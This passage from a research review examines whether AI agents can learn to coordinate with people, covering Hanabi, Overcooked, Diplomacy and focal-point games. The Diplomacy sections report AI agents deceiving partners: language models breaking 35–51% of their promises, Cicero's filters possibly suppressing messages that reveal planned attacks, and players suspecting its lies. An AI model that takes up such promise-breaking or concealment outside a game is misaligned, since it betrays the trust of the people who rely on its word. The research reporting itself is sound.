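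The human results come from a community with an unusually explicit culture. A second collection of games showed a similar gap (27.6 points) and a very similar pattern across situations, but it came from the same website. Casual players who have never studied the community's conventions might have a smaller gap, but the finesse is still a clear example of shared culture.

### Practising with imitations of people

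Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) gathered the second collection for *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, a test of how well AI cooperates with people. It contains 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live. Because experiments with people are slow and hard to repeat, the test replaces human partners with human proxies, which are models trained on records of human play. The researchers released 3,079 of the games and kept the rest and the proxies private.

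The researchers first trained models to imitate the moves in these games. Models trained only by imitation were fragile, scoring zero in 11–18% of two-player games with copies of themselves. The researchers then improved the models through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the imitated behaviour. The resulting proxies scored zero in no more than 0.1% of games. The proxies correctly predicted a person's next move 63% of the time, slightly less often than the imitation-only models.

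The challenge measures how well other agents play with these proxies. The table gives some of the two-player results.

| Agent paired with a proxy | Human games used in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to play with an imitation model | Full collection | 22.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.0 |
| Trained to play with an imitation model | 1,858 released games | 19.4 |
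| Other-Play | None | 13.9 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.2 |
| Imitation alone | 1,858 released games | 2.1 |

Off-belief learning used no human data, yet it scored higher than any method that used the released games. A good method of reasoning about hints was therefore more useful than a small sample of people's behaviour. With the full collection of games, training with an imitation model gave the highest score, though part of this advantage may come from the proxies having learned from the same games.

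The proxies may also make cooperation with people look easier than it is. Fukushima and Puphal trained their own imitations of human players and found that these kept the conventions people share with agents but lost the distinctively human ones. If the challenge's proxies also lack indirect hints, failing to understand such hints would barely hurt an agent's score. Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested their proxies with people.

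### Language models and the taught conventions

Dizdarević and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. With a two-player proxy, it averaged 5.4 points when the prompt gave only the state of the game and 9.9 when the prompt also described the community's conventions. The description made almost no difference with three players, where the model scored 14.4 without it and 14.6 with it. These figures come from only 100 games, compared with 1,000 for the other agents.

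A player evidently needs more than a description of a convention to use it well. Even with the description, the model scored zero in at least half of its two-player games. It had to apply the conventions while keeping track of the cards, the earlier hints and what its partner knew.

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models in teams of two to five copies of the same model. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, below the roughly 18 to 23 that the researchers estimated for experienced people. Teams kept their points after losing all their lives, so these scores cannot be compared with those from the challenge. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

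Reasoning models generally scored above 13 points and other models below 10, so reasoning seems to help, although the two groups also differ in other ways. Some of the benefit may come from keeping better track of what each card could be. In one version of the test, the game software gave the models this information, based on the hints so far. When four of the best models had to track it themselves, their average scores fell by 1.2 to 3.7 points.

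Ramesh and colleagues also mixed two models, Grok-3-mini and o4-mini, which had averaged 14.9 and 11.3 points in single-model teams. The mixed teams scored between those averages, whereas the scores of separately trained self-play agents often collapse when the agents are paired. The models may share conventions learned from human writing, or they may rely mostly on the literal content of hints, which would leave less to misunderstand. The researchers tested only this pair of models and included no human partners, so the result cannot distinguish between these explanations.

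## Can an agent learn to work with people without data from people?

In Hanabi, players have to work out what a partner means from a few hints. In the cooking game Overcooked, two cooks can see everything in the small kitchen they share, but they have to divide the work and avoid blocking each other. Since 2019, researchers have used Overcooked to study whether an agent needs records of human play to work well with people.

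Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the game. Players put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each soup earns the pair 20 points. There are five kitchens:

| Kitchen | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Players easily bump into each other |
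| Asymmetric Advantages | Each player is better placed for some jobs than for others |
| Coordination Ring | Players block each other unless both go round in the same direction |
| Forced Coordination | The players are in separate rooms, and neither can make a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions across a central counter is quicker than carrying them round it |

### Practising with a model of people

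Carroll and colleagues expected self-play to work less well for cooperation with people than for competitive games, because an opponent's mistake helps an agent but a partner's can ruin its plan.

They recorded 12 to 17 games between people in each kitchen. They used half of the games to train a model to imitate human moves, and then trained an agent to score as highly as possible with that model. They used the other half to build a second model to stand in for a person in tests. Agents trained by self-play did much worse with this second model than the agent trained with the first model.

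The researchers then recruited 60 people, each of whom played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. In three kitchens, the agent trained with the human model scored higher than the agents trained only with other agents, and in the other two it did about as well as the best of them. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually stuck to one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while people filled the other.

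The advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy, perhaps because people learned to work around the agents' habits. The researchers left out 41 games, many because the person was testing the agent's limits instead of cooking. When they included the uncooperative games, the advantage over self-play fell just short of statistical significance.

Carroll and colleagues concluded that designers should take real human behaviour into account during training. They also considered whether practising with the human model helped only because it behaved more erratically than a self-play agent, exposing the learning agent to more situations. They thought this unlikely, but suggested testing it by training a single agent in many different kitchens.

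### Practising with partners of varied skill

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, developed a method called Fictitious Co-Play that uses no human games in training. It has three steps:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, so that they can settle on different habits, such as which way to go round the ring.
2. Keep three versions of each agent: one from before training, one from when it had reached about half its final score, and one from the end. This gives 96 partners, from complete beginners to experts.
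3. Freeze these partners so that they stop learning, and train a new agent with partners drawn from them at random.

If *J*(π, π*ᵢ*) is the average score of the new agent π with partner *i*, training looks for the π that maximises

(1/96) Σ *J*(π, π*ᵢ*).

The partners can't adapt to the new agent, so it has to adapt to them.

When 114 people each played 20 one-minute games, they delivered more soups with this agent than with agents trained by self-play or with a human model. They also preferred it to both, though the evidence for preferring it to the agent trained with a human model was fairly weak (p = 0.047). One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me" and that others got stuck until the participant moved.

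Including unskilled partners in training helped the agent more than adding more partners did. When Strouse and colleagues trained an agent only with the finished versions of its partners, its deliveries with a human proxy fell from 10.6 to 4.7 a game. The early versions needed no extra training, because the researchers only had to save them while training the finished ones. Increasing the number of partner agents from 4 to 32 raised deliveries from 8.4 to 10.6, but increasing it to 128 raised them only to 10.8.

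The method needs no records of people, but it relies on the general fact that they differ in skill. People in the study often stood still, which untrained agents also do often but fully trained agents do rarely.

The comparison does not show that human data is useless. Strouse and colleagues had only five recorded games per kitchen and used half of them to train the human model. Their human models performed about as well overall as those of Carroll and colleagues, but a model based on more games might have been a better training partner. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) combines the two approaches in a model that generates training partners and can learn from both simulated agents and small amounts of human data.

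### Changing the kitchen or the route

An agent trained in one kitchen may learn a fixed series of moves instead of how to cook with someone. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) therefore kept self-play but varied the kitchen. Their program can generate up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens by moving the pots, ingredients and serving counters. A habit such as walking to the third square from the left is useless in most of them, so the agent has to learn something more general.

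The researchers trained the agent for 3 billion steps without using the five standard kitchens. They then had 80 people play in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The new agent scored higher with people than a Fictitious Co-Play agent, even though that agent had trained in the test kitchen. It scored lower than an agent trained in the test kitchen with E3T, a self-play method in which the training partner sometimes acts at random. But people gave the new agent the best ratings and collided with it least. Jha and colleagues suggest that it may have scored lower because it readily got out of people's way.

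Training in a single kitchen with Fictitious Co-Play or E3T prepared agents for new partners but not for new kitchens. The agents scored zero with separately trained partners in 100 newly generated kitchens.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, create varied partners without changing the kitchen. They choose a situation, such as a player standing at a certain point on a route, and penalise a training partner for entering it. In the simplest version, the partner's reward is

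*r* − α if the new situation is blocked, and *r* otherwise,

where *r* is the normal reward and α is the size of the penalty. The partner still has to make soup, so it finds another way to do so. Blocking a different situation produces a partner with different habits. The main agent trains with these partners and with copies of itself, but receives only the normal reward and doesn't know what is blocked. Some situations are hard to do without, such as picking up a plate, and blocking them would produce a useless partner. The method therefore blocks a situation less often the more the partner's expected score falls without it.

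Kang and colleagues first tried this with four agents that start in the middle of a grid and have to reach four different goals, which can be assigned in 24 ways. Self-play agents averaged 990 points with copies of themselves but only 77 with separately trained agents. Fictitious Co-Play raised the score with separately trained agents to 236, and state blocking raised it to 957.

The table shows average scores in Overcooked when separately trained agents played together.

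| Kitchen | Self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | Cross-environment training | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 52 | 168 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 81 | 160 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 499 | 479 | 251 | 493 |

The researchers also tested the agents with human proxies and with 40 people, who each played 35 one-minute games. State blocking scored highest in all five kitchens with both proxies and people. With people, its agents averaged 2.9 deliveries a game, compared with 2.6 for E3T, 1.4 for Fictitious Co-Play and 1.2 for self-play. They also had the fewest collisions per delivery. The tests with people matter more because proxies miss some of what people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found that models trained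 on human games did not reproduce the full range of ways people divided the cooking and serving.

State blocking used 30 million training steps, a hundredth as many as cross-environment training, so its higher scores did not come from more computation. However, its task was easier, because Kang and colleagues trained a separate agent for each kitchen and adjusted the method's settings each time, while the cross-environment agent had to work in all of them.

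### Clashing conventions or unfamiliar situations?

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that most failures in the original game happen because a new partner leads the agent into situations it did not see in training. For example, the partner might leave a plate on an unusual counter, and an agent that has never seen a plate there may stop working properly, even though the two players agree about what to do. The results above may therefore be weaker evidence than they seem that agents need to prepare for partners with different conventions.

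They illustrate this with a variant of the cat-or-dog guessing game from *Off-Belief Learning*. Alice presses one of several buttons, and each button lights one of its two numbered bulbs depending on the animal. Whichever button she presses, whether the number is odd or even reveals the animal, so Bob can guess correctly without any prior agreement with Alice. Yet a Bob trained by self-play failed with new partners, because he had only seen the bulbs for the button his training partner favoured. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random guessed correctly with every partner.

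To test this explanation in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents and paired them in all possible ways. They saved every tenth situation from these games and started further self-play from there. They repeated this ten times during training, without increasing the total number of training steps. The agents thus saw situations that other pairs had created, but they never trained with one another.

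| Kitchen | Self-play agent with its training partner | Self-play agent with other agents | With other agents, after training from saved situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

Wider experience recovered most of the lost points in three of the five kitchens, and in the other two there was almost no problem to solve. This is close to the explanation that Carroll and colleagues had thought unlikely. It may also be why Fictitious Co-Play needs unskilled partners, since beginners leave things in odd places and so widen the agent's experience.

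Conventions still seem to matter somewhat. In Coordination Ring, where two directions work equally well, the retrained agents scored 269 with their own partners, 71 points more than with others. The saved situations may also have carried some information about the other agents' habits. The experiment involved no people, so it explains why agents fail with one another better than why they fail with people. In Forced Coordination, separately trained self-play agents averaged 138 points in this experiment but only 10 in the tests by Kang and colleagues, so comparing methods within a study is safer than comparing them across studies.

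### A kitchen with a hidden recipe

Gessler and colleagues designed a new version, OvercookedV2, in which experience of many situations is not enough. Players see only part of the kitchen, and the dish they have to make varies. In the new test kitchens, only one player can see the recipe, so the other has to learn it from their partner.

In one kind of kitchen, the informed player can press a button that shows both players the recipe, but loses some points for doing so. In another, there is no button, but both players learn whether each delivery was correct, so they could work out a code as they play. In the third, the informed player can demonstrate the recipe by putting the right ingredient in the pot. The table gives average scores for separately trained agents in the simplest kitchen of each kind. Scores can be negative because mistakes lose points.

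| How players can share the recipe | Self-play | Training from saved situations | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying to show it | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Learning from deliveries | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Demonstrating it | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |

Self-play agents scored between 145 and 172 in these kitchens with their own training partners. They had invented private codes, such as placing a certain ingredient on the middle counter, which meant nothing to other agents. Training from saved situations helped most with demonstrations, where the partner's action has an obvious meaning, and much less when agents needed a shared signal. Gessler and colleagues expected off-belief learning to do well where players can give up points to press a button that shows the recipe, because the button's meaning doesn't depend on a convention. They expected it to struggle where players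 have to develop a code during the game.

### Where varied practice is enough

Training in varied environments alone may not prepare an agent for varied partners. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, used a task that rewards two agents only if they go to the same one of two places. An agent trained by self-play with many different locations coped with new locations but did worse with new partners. The researchers then trained a second agent with a group of such agents, again in varied locations, and had it predict what would happen next, which requires anticipating the partner. With new partners in new locations, the second agent scored about twice as much as the first. In Overcooked, an agent trained the same way scored more points with 73 people than agents trained with five earlier methods.

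This task resembles the choice between equal levers, except that each player can see where the other is heading. An agent doesn't need to know a partner's convention in advance if it can recognise and follow it in time. The same is true of the ring, where a person's first few steps show which way they are going and a wrong guess wastes only a moment. Practice in following many different partners can therefore replace data from people when partners' actions show their intentions and mistakes do little harm.

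Training with artificial partners is a poor substitute for data from people when the agent has to understand a signal the first time, as with the finesse in Hanabi. Many artificial partners, each with its own code, would teach an agent that codes vary, but not which one people use. If the players get feedback, an agent could in principle learn the code during the game, but none of the methods that Gessler and colleagues tested did this well.

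An agent can also learn about people without records of them playing the game. In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe distinct ways a real player might behave, then write a program for each to serve as a training partner. In Overcooked, the resulting agent averaged 31 points with whichever test partner suited it worst, compared with zero for agents trained by self-play or Fictitious Co-Play. However, its results varied widely between training runs, and the test partners were programs rather than people.

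Researchers do not know how much data from people would improve the best recent methods. Jha, Kang and Zhang each led a study that tested agents with people, but unlike Strouse and colleagues, they did not include an agent trained with a model of human play. All the Overcooked methods depend on a score that the designer knows and both players share. Strouse and colleagues warn that their method may produce poor partners if people approach the task with other aims. Practising with more agents that pursue the same score would not reveal those aims.

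## What did it take to play Diplomacy with people?

Partners in Hanabi and Overcooked share a score. In the board game Diplomacy, only one player can win outright, but hardly anyone does so without help from rivals. An agent has to know what people expect of an ally and judge when an ally would gain by betraying it.

Seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who gains 18 of them wins. If nobody wins, each player's share of the points is proportional to the square of the number of centres they hold. The average score is therefore one-seventh of the points, or 14.3%.

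Before each turn, players negotiate in private. They then all reveal their orders at once, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. A unit can hold its position, move, or support another unit, even a rival's. Support strengthens an attack only if it matches the attack exactly. If France supports an English move into Belgium and England moves into Holland instead, the support has no effect. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages, so they can show their intentions only through their moves.

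### Why self-play is safe in some games

Self-play works well in chess and two-player poker because they are two-player, zero-sum games. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Since my opponent can gain only what I lose, I can't be made worse off by a change in their strategy if I keep to mine. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, someone who picks each option at random a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent. A player with an equilibrium strategy needs no information about the opponent, and if there are several equilibria, it doesn't matter which one the player has learned.

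This reasoning fails on the narrow road, where both drivers lose if one switches sides. It also fails in Diplomacy, where the total number of points is fixed across the seven players, but two of them can both gain by taking points from the other five, and they have to agree on how.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested both situations with DORA, a method that learns by playing against itself, without any human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA scored 87% over 26 games against top players, or 78% after a correction for chance. The players had been free to practise against it first.

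The seven-player results were very different. The researchers put one agent in a game with six copies of another. SearchBot, one of the agents they used, was an earlier agent that combined search with models of human play.

| Single agent | Other six players | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
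| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Agent that began from models of human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |

DORA did badly even among agents that had learned by the same method, so its low scores don't simply reflect weak play. Each training run seems to have reached its own equilibrium, with its own habits about who attacks and who supports. The agent in the last row also improved through self-play, but its training games used only moves that a model of human play proposed. DORA's habits were not always a handicap, since it scored 22.8% among copies of DipNet, a weaker agent that imitated people.

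### Search with an anchor

Copying people is not enough either, because a model that only imitates players tends to be weaker than they are. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, therefore combined imitation with search in a method called piKL. It assumes that each player *i* tries to maximise

*U*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ *D*(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ).

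Here πᵢ is the player's policy, π₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's policies, and *u*ᵢ is the expected score. The anchor, τᵢ, is a policy learned from human games that gives the probability that a person would choose each action. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the player's policy departs from the anchor and is zero when the two are the same. The number λ sets how much a departure counts.

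If a player chooses one action *a* with certainty, the divergence is −log τᵢ(*a*), and the formula becomes

expected score + λ log(probability that a person would choose the action).

Suppose an agent can either support its ally or make a surprise attack on it. Supporting has an expected score of 0.25, and people do it 60% of the time in this position. Attacking has an expected score of 0.30, but people do it only 1% of the time. With natural logarithms, the totals are:

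| λ | Support the ally | Attack the ally | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.300 | Attack |
| 0.003 | 0.248 | 0.286 | Attack |
| 0.03 | 0.235 | 0.162 | Support |

The choice changes when λ is about 0.012. A very small λ gives ordinary search, and a very large one gives imitation.

In a real game, the agent must also predict what everyone else will do. It considers up to 30 likely actions for each player and estimates the value of the positions they would lead to. It then revises its predictions repeatedly, giving each action a probability proportional to

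τᵢ(*a*) × exp(*Q*ᵢ(*a*)/λ),

where *Q*ᵢ(*a*) is the action's expected score given the current predictions about the others. Human habits thus make some actions more likely at the start, and search then shifts the probabilities towards actions that would benefit the player.

Jacob and colleagues found that, with λ at 0.1, the method predicted people's orders about as well as imitation did, and scored 1.4 times as much when playing with six copies of the imitation model. With λ at 0.001, it was slightly better than search without an anchor at both predicting people's orders and scoring points. DORA's most likely orders matched people's only 29.1% of the time.

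### Diplodocus among people

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent called Diplodocus, which was trained using anchored search during self-play. Diplodocus assumes that λ varies among players, with values from 0.0001 to 0.1 on most turns, but it uses 0.0001 for its own orders. In the example above, it would expect a player whose λ is 0.1 to support the ally about 36 times as often as attack, but it would itself attack. Knowledge of human habits can help an agent predict people without making it more willing to cooperate.

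The researchers entered two versions of Diplodocus and two other agents in a tournament of 200 no-press games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that one player was an agent but not which one. The ranks below are among the 43 participants, human or machine, who played at least five games, and the margins are one standard error.

| Agent | Use of human games | Average score | Rank |
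|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Anchor in training and play | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Anchor in training and play, with less weight in training | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | Trained to do well among imitations of people | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people or than BRBot, but its lead over DORA is much harder to attribute to chance. DORA, which learned by self-play without human data, still scored close to the 14.3% average.

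Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which agent had played. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with, though they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low's cooperation poor. One expert wrote that DORA "doesn't seem to understand or account for vindictiveness" and that it kept expecting a neighbour not to attack. Another noticed that DORA attacked too many players at once without considering that they would turn against it. Crandall and his co-authors had listed emotions among the things that help people cooperate. DORA's problem in these games was failing to anticipate people's emotions, and an agent could learn to anticipate them without having any of its own.

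Computation made a large difference too. In an earlier test by Jacob and colleagues, eight agents played in randomly mixed groups. The imitation model scored 7.9% without search and 32.9% with anchored search. Search without an anchor scored 31.3%, but it was still limited to moves that the imitation model predicted people might make. The anchor was therefore only one of the ways human games guided the search.

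Bakhtin and colleagues argue that in games involving cooperation, self-play alone can't guarantee good results with people "even with infinite compute and memory". Their evidence fits this, but it doesn't show that intuition and culture matter more than computation, because the strongest agents used records of human play to predict what people would do and extensive search to decide how to respond.

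### How Cicero tied its words to its plans

Cicero, an agent from Meta, plays the full game, in which players negotiate in ordinary language. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, trained its language model on text from the internet and then on messages from 40,408 human games. A planner based on piKL controls what the model writes:

1. A model trained on human games predicts each player's orders from the board and the conversation so far.
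2. The planner adjusts these predictions according to what would benefit each player.
3. Cicero chooses its own orders. It also selects orders that it would like the recipient to give, from among those the recipient is likely to accept.
4. The language model writes a message that fits both sets of orders.
5. Filters remove most messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or would lower Cicero's expected score.

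Cicero repeats its planning whenever it sends or receives a message. In one example, it plays France and offers to end a fight with England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw, and moves its fleet away. If England replies with hostility, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance that England will attack, so it attacks Edinburgh with its fleet and leaves its armies on the coast to defend. If England agrees but asks France to leave two centres exposed, Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies where they are.

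Experts judged unfiltered messages that Cicero wrote in 126 situations. When the model was given the planned orders, 93% of its messages were consistent with the plan, compared with 83% when it was given only the board and the conversation. Cicero was largely honest because, like S#, it based its messages on the moves it planned to make. However, its plan could still change before the turn ended, and the filters could block a message that revealed an attack.

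In 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with 82 people, who did not know they were playing with an AI. It averaged 25.8% of the points, more than twice their average of 12.4%, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Negotiations lasted only five minutes a turn, which may have helped hide its mistakes. Cicero planned its messages around the current turn and did not model how they might affect its relationships with other players later in the game.

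### Strategy or persuasion?

These results don't show whether Cicero succeeded by negotiating well or by giving good orders. To find out, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues first ran 180 games between copies of Cicero (*More Victories, Less Cooperation*, 2024). In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. Of those that could, some wrote freely, some sent only messages about moves, and some sent random messages from old games. The copies that sent only messages about moves did best, but they gained only about 0.2 more supply centres than those that sent random messages, a difference that chance could explain. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres.

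Every player in this experiment was a copy of Cicero, so all of them, including the silent ones, had learned the same expectations about how people move. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of computation from the effect of knowledge about people. Messages could also matter more when the other players are human.

The researchers then ran 24 games in which two to four people played with copies of Cicero, knowing that some players were machines. Copies of Cicero won 20 games. Cicero filled 99 of the 168 places, so it would have won about 14 games if everyone had played equally well. It also finished with more centres on average than people did with each of the seven powers.

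Cicero's messages were less persuasive than people's. The researchers recorded each player's planned orders before negotiation, and counted persuasion as successful if the player then adopted a suggested move that was not in the plan. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, while Cicero succeeded in 10.9%.

Cicero seems to have kept its word more often than people did. The researchers detected broken commitments in 0.8% of its messages to people, compared with 1.5% of messages between people. These figures are rough, because only about half of the cases their software flagged were real. Yet players suspected Cicero of lying about twice as often, in 14.4% of its messages compared with 7.1% of messages from people. They also admitted to lying in about 5% of their messages to Cicero, compared with 2% of those to other people.

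### General-purpose language models at the table

Cicero needed a large collection of human games and a specially built planner. By 2025, general-purpose language models could finish games without either. For *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) gave models a written description of the board and a list of legal moves. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Larger models generally scored higher, and OpenAI's o3 scored highest.

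The models had trouble with the orders that cooperation depends on. The game rejected 6–14% of their orders, and without special instructions they rarely used support orders, and those they did use were often invalid. Duffy and colleagues had another language model check whether four of the models kept their promises over eight games each. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51%. All four broke at least about two-thirds of their promises to support another player's unit. Some of these broken promises may have been failed orders rather than betrayals, because the check also counted failures to act.

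Strategic skill and good relations did not always go together. Of the two highest scorers, o3 kept much better relations with other players than Kimi K2 did, but led by only 0.65 points. When the researchers removed negotiation, o3's lead grew to 3.1 points. They suggest that o3 may have held back from taking territory from its allies.

Other researchers have trained language models to play Diplomacy. *DipLLM* (2025) adapted Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to the version without messages. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model on the full game, using Duffy's software. The model plays several times under the same conditions, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the average of those attempts.

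Models can also learn how people negotiate from records of human games. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label eight tactics in messages between people. Players who used any of these tactics more tended to gain more centres. The correlation was strongest for discussing specific moves (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20). The tactics may not have caused the gains, since a player with good prospects may also have more to discuss. Language models used a different mix of tactics from people, but further training on human messages brought them closer. The models wrote their messages for positions from recorded games, so the comparison doesn't show whether a person would have accepted their offers.

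## Have language models learned enough human culture to coordinate with people?

DORA and the self-play agents in Hanabi did badly with unfamiliar partners because they had learned only from their own games. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, so it may have many of the associations people use to find a focal point. It could still fail to use them when it has to choose, and they may be more common in some populations than in others.

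### Matching without communicating

Aharon and colleagues gave language models the questions that Bardsley and his co-authors had asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, 14 from each city. Each question lists a few options, such as five times of the week. Two players are told to coordinate, and they win points only if they choose the same option. The researchers tested more than 20 models and asked each question 90 times, 30 in each of three random orders. Their main comparison covers seven models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families, whose full reasoning they could read. It leaves out newer commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, so its findings may not hold for them.

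The study measures agreement with the coordination index. If *n* players answer a question and *m*ⱼ of them choose option *j*, the index is

Σ *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1),

which is the probability that two players drawn at random chose the same option. Suppose that ten players choose among five times of the week. Six choose Saturday night, three choose Friday lunchtime and one chooses Monday morning. The index is (6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (10 × 9) = 0.4. Multiplying by the number of options gives a normalised index of 2, which means that the players match twice as often as they would by choosing at random. With five options, the highest possible score is 5.

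When told simply to pick an option, the models agreed with one another more than people did, because people's tastes vary. When told to coordinate, the seven models together were competitive with people in Amsterdam but clearly worse than people in Nottingham. The table shows the normalised index for people and for two of the model families, with and without a prompt about local culture.

| Players told to coordinate | Amsterdam | Nottingham |
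|---|---|---|
| People | 1.85 | 2.18 |
| Llama models, plain prompt | 2.24 | 2.50 |
| Llama models, cultural prompt | 2.59 | 2.66 |
| Qwen models, plain prompt | 1.92 | 2.14 |
| Qwen models, cultural prompt | 2.80 | 2.31 |

Models from the same family agreed with each other about as well as people did, or better, even in Nottingham. Part of the shortfall there may therefore come from combining families that favour different options.

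People in Nottingham used several kinds of cue, whereas GPT-oss-120B mostly chose options that were central in some way. Models also used cues that few people would notice. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, most people chose 2000 when they had to guess a partner's answer, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.

When Aharon and colleagues ran GPT-oss at low, medium and high reasoning levels, longer reasoning did not improve its coordination and sometimes made it worse. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option in the list. That rule is useless when the order is random, because the partner may see a different option first.

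The cultural prompt helped much more, bringing the seven models up to the human level or above in both cities. It told the model, for example, that it came from Nottingham and had to match a person from there by considering what the two of them would like to do or have. On the question about times of the week, people had overwhelmingly chosen Saturday night, while the models had split between two answers. With the cultural prompt, the models nearly always chose Saturday night too, and their index rose to 4.74. They had evidently learned what Saturday night means to people but had not applied it under the plain prompt. However, the plain prompt had described the partner as another language model, so some of the improvement may come from telling the models that they were playing with a person.

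Even this prompt could backfire when combined with long reasoning. GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978 because Nottingham Forest won the English football league that year, and it chose red from a list of colours because the club plays in red. Both choices are based on facts about Nottingham, but its residents wouldn't necessarily expect each other to make them.

### Agreement with people is a different test

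Members of two groups can agree strongly among themselves even when the groups favour different answers. One Nottingham question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Most people who tried to coordinate chose Florida, and their index was 2.88. Models prompted to choose the option most unlike the others had almost the same index, 2.86, but favoured Ontario, the only option outside the United States. Choosing Ontario for that reason is sound, but a model that does so will usually fail to match a person.

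Aharon and colleagues measured this problem by mixing people's recorded answers with answers from GPT-oss-120B. When the task was to coordinate, adding the model's answers lowered the normalised index in Nottingham by 0.87 with the plain prompt and by 0.49 with the cultural one. In Amsterdam, the index fell by 0.54 and 0.09, respectively.

In a pool that is half people and half model, about a quarter of the possible pairs are two people, a quarter are two model answers, and half are one of each. People in Nottingham scored 2.18 among themselves, so with the cultural prompt the pool scored about 1.69. If the model's answers agreed with one another as well as people's did, the mixed pairs must have scored about 1.2, since

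¼ × 2.18 + ¼ × 2.18 + ½ × 1.2 ≈ 1.69.

That is only slightly better than chance. If the model agreed with itself more than people agreed with each other, the mixed pairs did even worse. So the cultural prompt made models agree with one another about as often as people do, but it did not make them reliable partners for people from Nottingham.

### Dividing disks on a board

The models did better in a game where the focal point is visible on the board. In the Bargaining Table, two players each have a square on a 9 × 9 grid that also holds disks of different values. Without communicating, each player assigns every disk to one player or the other. If they agree on a disk, the player assigned it gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of that value. Aharon and colleagues had GPT-oss play against choices that 93 university students had made in an earlier experiment. The table compares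 GPT-oss with people and with two simple rules by total payoff across all games.

| First player | First player's payoff | Other person's payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| Rule: every disk to oneself | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |
| Rule: each disk to the nearest player | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| GPT-oss | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |

GPT-oss earned more with people than people earned with each other, but it did slightly worse than a rule based only on distance. Distance works well because both players can see it and it suggests a fair division.

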